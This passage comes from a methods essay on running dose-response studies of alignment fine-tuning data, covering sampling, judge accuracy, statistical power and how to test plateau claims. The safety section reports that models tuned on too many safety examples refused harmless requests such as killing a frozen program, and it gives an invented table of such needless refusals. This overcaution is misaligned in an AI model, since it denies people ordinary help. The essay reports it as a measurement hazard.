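Aouad and colleagues could trace a slow rise because a single model both labeled their training pairs and scored the results. A study in which people write the data and judge the answers has more sources of error, but it can still hold constant most of the factors that varied with dose in earlier work.

### Naming the response

Before choosing a test, a team should write down which property the data is meant to change. The description should be specific enough to show which tests could detect the change, such as "fewer factual errors in answers to medical questions" rather than "helpfulness." The team should also decide beforehand whether useful extra length counts as an improvement, since that determines how to adjust scores for length.

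Without such a definition, almost any change can be taken for the response. Harada and colleagues mapped 757 fine-tuned models by the probabilities they gave to text from 13 evaluation tasks. Models trained on 1,000 examples tended to lie near the center and models trained on 20,000 nearer the edge. The researchers inferred that extra data can pull a model away from the optimum. But a model could move outward by getting better or by getting worse, so the models' accuracy scores are more relevant evidence.

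Some data improves one property and worsens another. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a LLaMA model could become substantially safer when safety examples made up 3% of its fine-tuning data, a few hundred demonstrations. With too many, the models refused harmless requests that looked like dangerous ones. Such a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, for example. Standard benchmarks showed no significant loss of capability or helpfulness, so a team that relied on them could have missed the problem.

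The following numbers are invented to show what this does to a dose-response curve.

| Safety examples | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 250 | 15% | 3% | 9% |
| 500 | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 7% | 22% | 14.5% |

Beyond about 500 examples, harmful answers level off but needless refusals increase. Someone who measured only harmful answers would miss that increase and might conclude that adding more examples was wasteful but did no damage. The average of the two measures is lowest at 500 only because it treats a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, which few developers would accept without argument. Plotting the two measures separately lets readers decide how to weigh them.

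A study should also report the safety dose both as a number of examples and as a share of the training data, because either could determine how the model behaves. If a team keeps 300 safety examples and doubles the rest of the training data, the number stays the same but the share falls.

### Random samples from one pool

All the doses should come from one pool of examples, shuffled once. The team takes the first 250 examples, then the first 500, the first 1,000 and so on. Each dose contains all the smaller ones, and average quality stays the same apart from chance. Taking the best examples first, as LIMA's recipe did, lowers average quality as the dose grows. Taking them in order of collection, as Meta did with its comparisons, means that larger doses also include newer examples.

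When samples are nested, each larger dose contains the smaller ones, so if the first 250 examples happen to be poor, they affect every dose. The team should therefore repeat the study with several shuffles. The pool should also be larger than the largest dose, because otherwise every shuffle produces the same set at that dose. The repeated runs there would then differ only in training randomness, and the error bar would be too small where a plateau is in question.

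The number of training examples should double from one model to the next, because gains per example usually shrink as the dose grows. With equal steps of 1,000 examples, most of the models would fall in a range where performance changes little. The series should start with a model trained on zero examples, to show how much of the gain comes from the first few. It should also extend at least three or four doublings past the supposed plateau, so a study claiming that returns flatten at 2,000 examples should include a model trained on 16,000 or 32,000.

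### Separating examples, tokens and prompts

Adding examples normally adds tokens and distinct prompts too. A few extra training sets can separate the effects of the three. In the hypothetical design below, each prompt has either one answer or four different answers.

| Set | Distinct prompts | Examples | Tokens per answer | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
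| B | 4,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 800,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 800,000 |
| D | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 800,000 |

Sets B and C have the same numbers of examples and tokens, so a difference between them comes from the number of prompts. Sets C and D have the same prompts and the same number of tokens, but one has short answers and the other has long ones. If B beats A but C doesn't, the developer should pay for new prompts rather than for more answers to old ones. This check would have been useful for Dong and colleagues' math set, which has many solutions per question.

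The comparison between C and D is harder to interpret because making an answer four times longer also changes its content. In D, the model learns to give a different kind of answer as well as a longer one.

### Training settings and repeated runs

Using the same training settings at every dose favors the doses those settings suit. Moon and colleagues got their best results from 1,000 examples with 15 passes, and there is no reason to expect 15 passes to be best for 32,000. Researchers should search over learning rates and numbers of passes at every dose, trying the same number of combinations each time.

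The team should try the same number of settings at each data size because the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, even when no setting is better than another. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of four is about 1.0 points above the average and the best of 16 about 1.8. To avoid counting this gain as progress, the team should choose settings on validation prompts, then train new models with the chosen settings and test only those.

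Harada and colleagues instead used a constant learning rate to compare 1,000 with 20,000 examples, although most of their models used one that declined along a cosine curve. A declining schedule stretches with the length of training, so models trained on different doses go through different sequences of learning rates even if they share the schedule. A constant rate removes that difference, though the best constant rate may still depend on the dose.

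Several models per dose are needed because extra test prompts can't average out the luck of a training run. The standard error of a dose's score is roughly

SE = √(*σ*² / *r* + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs, *r* the number of runs, *p* the win rate and *n* the number of prompts. Suppose *σ* is 1.5 points. With 2,180 prompts and a win rate near 50%, a single run gives a standard error of 1.8 points, most of it from training. Five runs reduce it to 1.3.

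### Tests with room to improve

A dose-response study needs a test on which scores can still rise, and a test can stop meeting this requirement as models improve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, so more alignment data could hardly raise their scores.

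The questions come in families of four close variants. When answers had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and all four variants, the same five models averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between the rates of succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. A study of whether more data makes a model reliable could therefore find that reliability keeps improving after ordinary accuracy appears to flatten.

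Stricter scoring doesn't make a gain easier to detect, though. Suppose a model answers each of the 544 questions once, its errors are independent, and a family of four counts as correct only if all its answers are right. A rise in accuracy from 96% to 98% then lifts the family score from 85% to 92%, but the standard error also grows, from 0.7 points for 544 questions to 2.7 for 136 families. Each gain is about 2.7 times the standard error of its score. The reason to use the family score is that it measures reliability, which is the response of interest.

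How the questions were chosen affects what the exam can measure. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. A developer studying one of those five would start from a score that is somewhat too low, because the selection used that model's own failures, including unlucky ones. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Text demonstrations might do little for those questions, in which case a flat overall score would not show whether the demonstrations helped with the rest.

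Researchers need to recheck headroom before each study because models can improve quickly. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models made significant progress on the exam within six months. Google is also collecting new questions that current models get wrong, so a study has to use the same version of the exam for every dose.

No single test measures the response to alignment data well. Automatic benchmarks, open-ended prompts and fact checks have different weaknesses, so the team should use several and name one as the main test in advance. Otherwise, with ten tests, someone can nearly always find one curve that has flattened. If a benchmark requires a particular answer format, the training data at every dose should include examples in that format, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for new ability.

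### Checking the judge before the models

An LLM judge needs its own test, on pairs of answers like those in the study. Suppose the judge agrees with people's preference on a share *a* of pairs and errs at random on the rest. If people prefer the larger dose on a share *q* of prompts, the judge's win rate is

0.5 + (2*a* − 1)(*q* − 0.5)

The number of prompts needed to detect the preference grows by about 1 / (2*a* − 1)².

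| Judge's agreement with people | Judged win rate when people prefer the larger dose 60% of the time | Prompts needed, compared with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 1.6 times |
| 70% | 54% | 6 times |
| 60% | 52% | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The last row is a flat line at any dose. Some judges come close to this, even among the strongest models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between the two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leaders on general tests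 of AI agents.

If a team trained models on growing amounts of data about research judgment and used a judge that couldn't tell better proposals from worse ones, it would see a plateau from the first dose even if the proposals kept improving. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same prompt, models focus too much on how well each proposal addresses the prompt. A dose comparison always uses two answers to the same prompt, so it is the harder case.

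*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that control household robots, breaks each episode into specific items for a judge to check. On a sample of these items, the judge agreed with the majority of three annotators about 90% of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with one another. When the researchers scored the recordings again, the judge gave the same outcome for all 273 judged episodes. Replacing a vague verdict with concrete items may also help a dose-response study, provided the items cover the response the study is meant to measure.

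Judges and raters should see the larger dose's answer on the left in half of the comparisons. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of good and bad design choices that had a position skew of 0.916 until the team randomized the sides, which brought it to an even split. Randomizing didn't help with pairs that were too hard to tell apart.

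### Human comparisons between doses

Raters should directly compare responses from models trained on different doses, without knowing which model wrote which. Most studies instead compare each model with a fixed reference model and subtract one win rate from the other, which combines the sampling errors of both. With 300 prompts, a direct comparison has a standard error of 2.9 points. The difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of 4.1 points and takes twice as many judgments. When win rates are near 50%, the expected gain is about the same size in both designs, so the direct comparison needs only a quarter as many judgments for equal precision.

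Preference ratings alone can't establish whether the answers became more accurate. A smaller group of experts, with sources and enough time, should count the factual errors in a sample of answers from each dose. If answers average one error at the low dose and half an error at the high dose, and errors occur independently, only 100 answers from each dose are needed for the difference to be about four standard errors.

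Baig and colleagues describe a way to get better judgments from experts. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the text. Estimated agreement was 53% for judgments before discussion and 68% for those researchers felt strongly confident about afterward. The team measured agreement with members of the other pair, so partners persuading each other didn't inflate the figure. The gain still combines the effect of discussion with that of dropping less confident judgments.

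To reach 77%, the team kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. That filter makes sense for a benchmark of judges, but in a dose study it would discard most comparisons between neighboring doses, which mostly produce answers of similar quality. A dose study should keep the close pairs and let raters mark ties.

Rules for excluding raters also have to be set before any results are calculated. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel mathematical proofs are, one of four raters took a median of about seven seconds over material designed for 90 to 120 seconds of reading. The researchers flagged this only after calculating results with all four raters, and then built the consistency test that became their criterion for exclusion. The exclusion looks justified, but a reader can't know whether they would have chosen the same test if the results had been different.

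That consistency test also shows why such figures need to be compared with chance. Each judge saw 12 pairs three times, and a vote counted as consistent if it matched the judge's own majority for that pair. Three random votes all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, which gives an average of 3 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.25 matches per pair. A judge choosing at random would therefore average 27 out of 36, while the language models scored 33 to 35. Even a perfect score would show only that a judge is consistent, since a judge that always prefers the longer text would also get one.

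### Noise from the questions

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) analyzed 50 answers from Qwen3-8B to each question on six benchmarks, randomly split into two blocks of 25. The questions the model tended to get right were mostly the same in both blocks, with a rank correlation of at least 0.85 on every benchmark. So for a given model, some questions are consistently easier than others.

It follows that every dose should answer the same questions, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel. If the model answers each of *n* questions *k* times, and *p*_i is its chance of getting question *i* right, the variance of its average score is

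(1/*n*) [variance of *p*_i + average of *p*_i(1 − *p*_i) / *k*]

Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the second term. Suppose there are 300 questions, with an average *p*_i of 50% and a standard deviation of 35 points between questions. The standard error is 2.9 points with one answer per question and 2.2 with five, and more answers cannot bring it below 2.0.

The difference between two doses can be estimated more precisely when both are tested on the same questions. If extra data raises the chance of success equally on every question, the first term, which reflects variation between questions, cancels out. The standard error of the difference is then 2.9 points with one answer per question, compared with 4.1 for two separate sets of questions, and five answers per question reduce it to 1.3. Real gains vary from question to question, so the true standard error will be somewhat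 higher.

Similar questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For groups of *m* questions whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 2.5, so 544 questions provide as much information as about 218 independent ones. Baig and colleagues limited this problem by using each proposal in at most ten pairs. They also calculated the error bars in their analysis of human agreement by resampling whole prompts.

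### What 300 prompts can detect

LIMA and Jha and colleagues both used 300 open-ended test prompts, which is a common number. Suppose a study covers five doses, each double the last, and each doubling truly adds 3 percentage points to a win rate near 50%. For simplicity, assume that errors at different doses are independent and that training adds no noise.

| Comparison | True gain | Standard error | Chance of a significant result |
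|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighboring doses | 3 points | 4.1 | 11% |
| Smallest and largest dose | 12 points | 4.1 | 84% |
| Straight line through all five | 3 points per doubling | 0.9 | 91% |

A team that tests each step separately will more likely than not find no significant gain at any of them, and so may report a plateau even though the model improves steadily, by 12 points across the range. Analyzing all the doses together gives a clear result from the same data.

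Detecting the gain from one doubling of the data takes far more prompts than detecting the gain from four. In a direct comparison, a study needs about 2,180 prompts to have an 80% chance of finding a 3-point edge over 50% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 135 to find the 12-point edge across four doublings. If the judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs, the 2,180 rises to about 3,400.

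### Saturating and non-saturating curves

A plateau claim is partly a claim about the shape of the curve, so the team should fit shapes with and without a ceiling. Pharmacologists use the Emax model for effects that level off:

E(*d*) = E₀ + E_max *d*^h / (ED₅₀^h + *d*^h)

Here E₀ is the score at a dose of zero, E_max is the most the data can add, ED₅₀ is the dose that adds half of E_max, and *h* sets how steeply the curve rises. A log-linear curve, E(*d*) = *a* + *b* log₂ *d*, adds *b* points with every doubling of the dose and has no ceiling. A power law, E(*d*) = *c* *d*^k with *k* above zero, also has no ceiling.

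These shapes can be almost impossible to tell apart over the range a study covers. In this hypothetical case, the Emax curve has E₀ = 30, E_max = 40, ED₅₀ = 4,000 and *h* = 0.5, and the other curves match it at 1,000 and 16,000 examples.

| Examples | Emax | Log-linear | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| 2,000 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 46.3 |
| 4,000 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| 8,000 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.0 |
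| 16,000 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 64,000 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| 256,000 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Up to 16,000 examples, the three curves never differ by more than half a point, which is too little for any test discussed here to detect reliably. At 256,000, they are more than eight points apart. A good fit to an Emax curve is therefore no evidence of a ceiling unless the study includes doses large enough for the curves to separate. A useful check is to fit all three curves without the largest dose and see which best predicts the result at that dose.

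The Emax model has four constants to estimate, so five doses barely constrain it. The log-linear formula is undefined at zero, so a study has to leave out the untrained model or change the formula to log₂(1 + *d*/*d*₀), which adds *d*₀ as another constant. None of the three formulas can describe a score that improves and then gets worse, as the average in the safety table did.

### Showing that the remaining gain is small

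To establish a plateau, a team has to show that any remaining gain is too small to matter. Finding no difference between two doses isn't enough, because a small enough study would find no difference between any two models. The team first fixes a margin, such as one point per doubling, based on what another doubling of the data would cost and what a point is worth. It then estimates the gain per doubling from the supposed start of the plateau upward and calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit (the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors). The plateau claim stands if that limit is below the margin.

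| Estimated gain per doubling | Standard error | Upper limit | Conclusion with a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | Undecided |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Plateau |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.9 | Plateau, although the gain is real |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.8 | Still rising |

Many published plateaus resemble the first row, where the estimated gain isn't significantly different from zero but the data is also compatible with a gain of nearly four points per doubling. In the third row, the gain is clearly statistically significant, but the developer has already decided that a gain of less than a point isn't worth paying for.

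A team must choose the margin and the dose at which the plateau supposedly starts before seeing the results. Otherwise, it can set the margin just above the upper confidence limit it observed. It can also pick the flattest stretch of a noisy curve, which will usually look like a plateau, so it should confirm a starting point found this way on new prompts and newly trained models. If win rates are well above 50%, setting the margin in log-odds avoids mistaking a ceiling effect for a plateau.

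Suppose the true gain is zero and a team wants an 80% chance of showing that it is below one point per doubling, using five doses one doubling apart. The standard error of the slope must then be at most 0.40 points. Without training noise, that takes about 1,550 prompts per dose. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each dose gets one run, training noise alone adds 0.47 points to the standard error, so no number of prompts is enough. With five runs per dose, roughly 2,140 prompts per dose are enough.

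### The cost objection and a cheaper design

Few teams will run all of this. At each of eight doses from 250 to 32,000 examples, a team would try 16 combinations of settings and then do five final runs, training 168 models in total. That is feasible for small models, since Harada and colleagues trained 1,070 with around 7 billion parameters. Getting the human data is harder, because the full design requires buying all 32,000 examples, which is the purchase a developer hopes to avoid by finding out whether 2,000 are enough.

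A developer that expects to train many models can partly offset the cost of a dose-response study by spreading it across them, provided that the result carries over to the next base model. It can also buy data in stages, each time reshuffling everything collected so far and retraining on the smaller doses, so that newer examples don't appear only in the larger sets. Each stage adds another chance to declare a plateau too early, so each needs a stricter threshold for declaring one. Model-written answers are cheaper than human ones, but a plateau with them may not mean that returns to human data would also flatten.

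Training can also use fewer resources. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, and Harada and colleagues found that the resulting models were barely distinguishable on their map from fully trained ones. Full training still did better on math that required a lot of reasoning, while LoRA did slightly better on open-ended questions. A team could measure the whole curve with LoRA and repeat only the smallest and largest doses with full training.

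A minimum design might use the base model and random nested samples of 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 examples, with a short search for training settings and three final runs at each dose. Every model is scored on one automatic benchmark with known headroom. People then make blind, direct comparisons between the answers of the 2,000-example and 32,000-example models on 300 prompts, 100 for each pair of runs, and experts count the errors in 100 answers from each dose.

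If the raters split evenly, the upper limit on the gain is about 5.2 points over four doublings, or 1.3 per doubling, again assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That would rule out a steady gain of 3 points per doubling but would not meet a one-point margin, which would take about 570 prompts. If Zhou and colleagues had used their 300 test prompts this way, with the models they had already trained, readers would have known much more about LIMA's plateau.

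This design can't show the exact shape of the curve or where flattening began between 2,000 and 32,000 examples. It also can't separate the effect of more prompts from that of more tokens. A team that can't afford 32,000 examples can stop at 8,000, but two doublings would give a weaker upper limit. With the same 300 prompts and an even split, that limit would be 2.6 points per doubling, and the team could claim nothing about larger doses.
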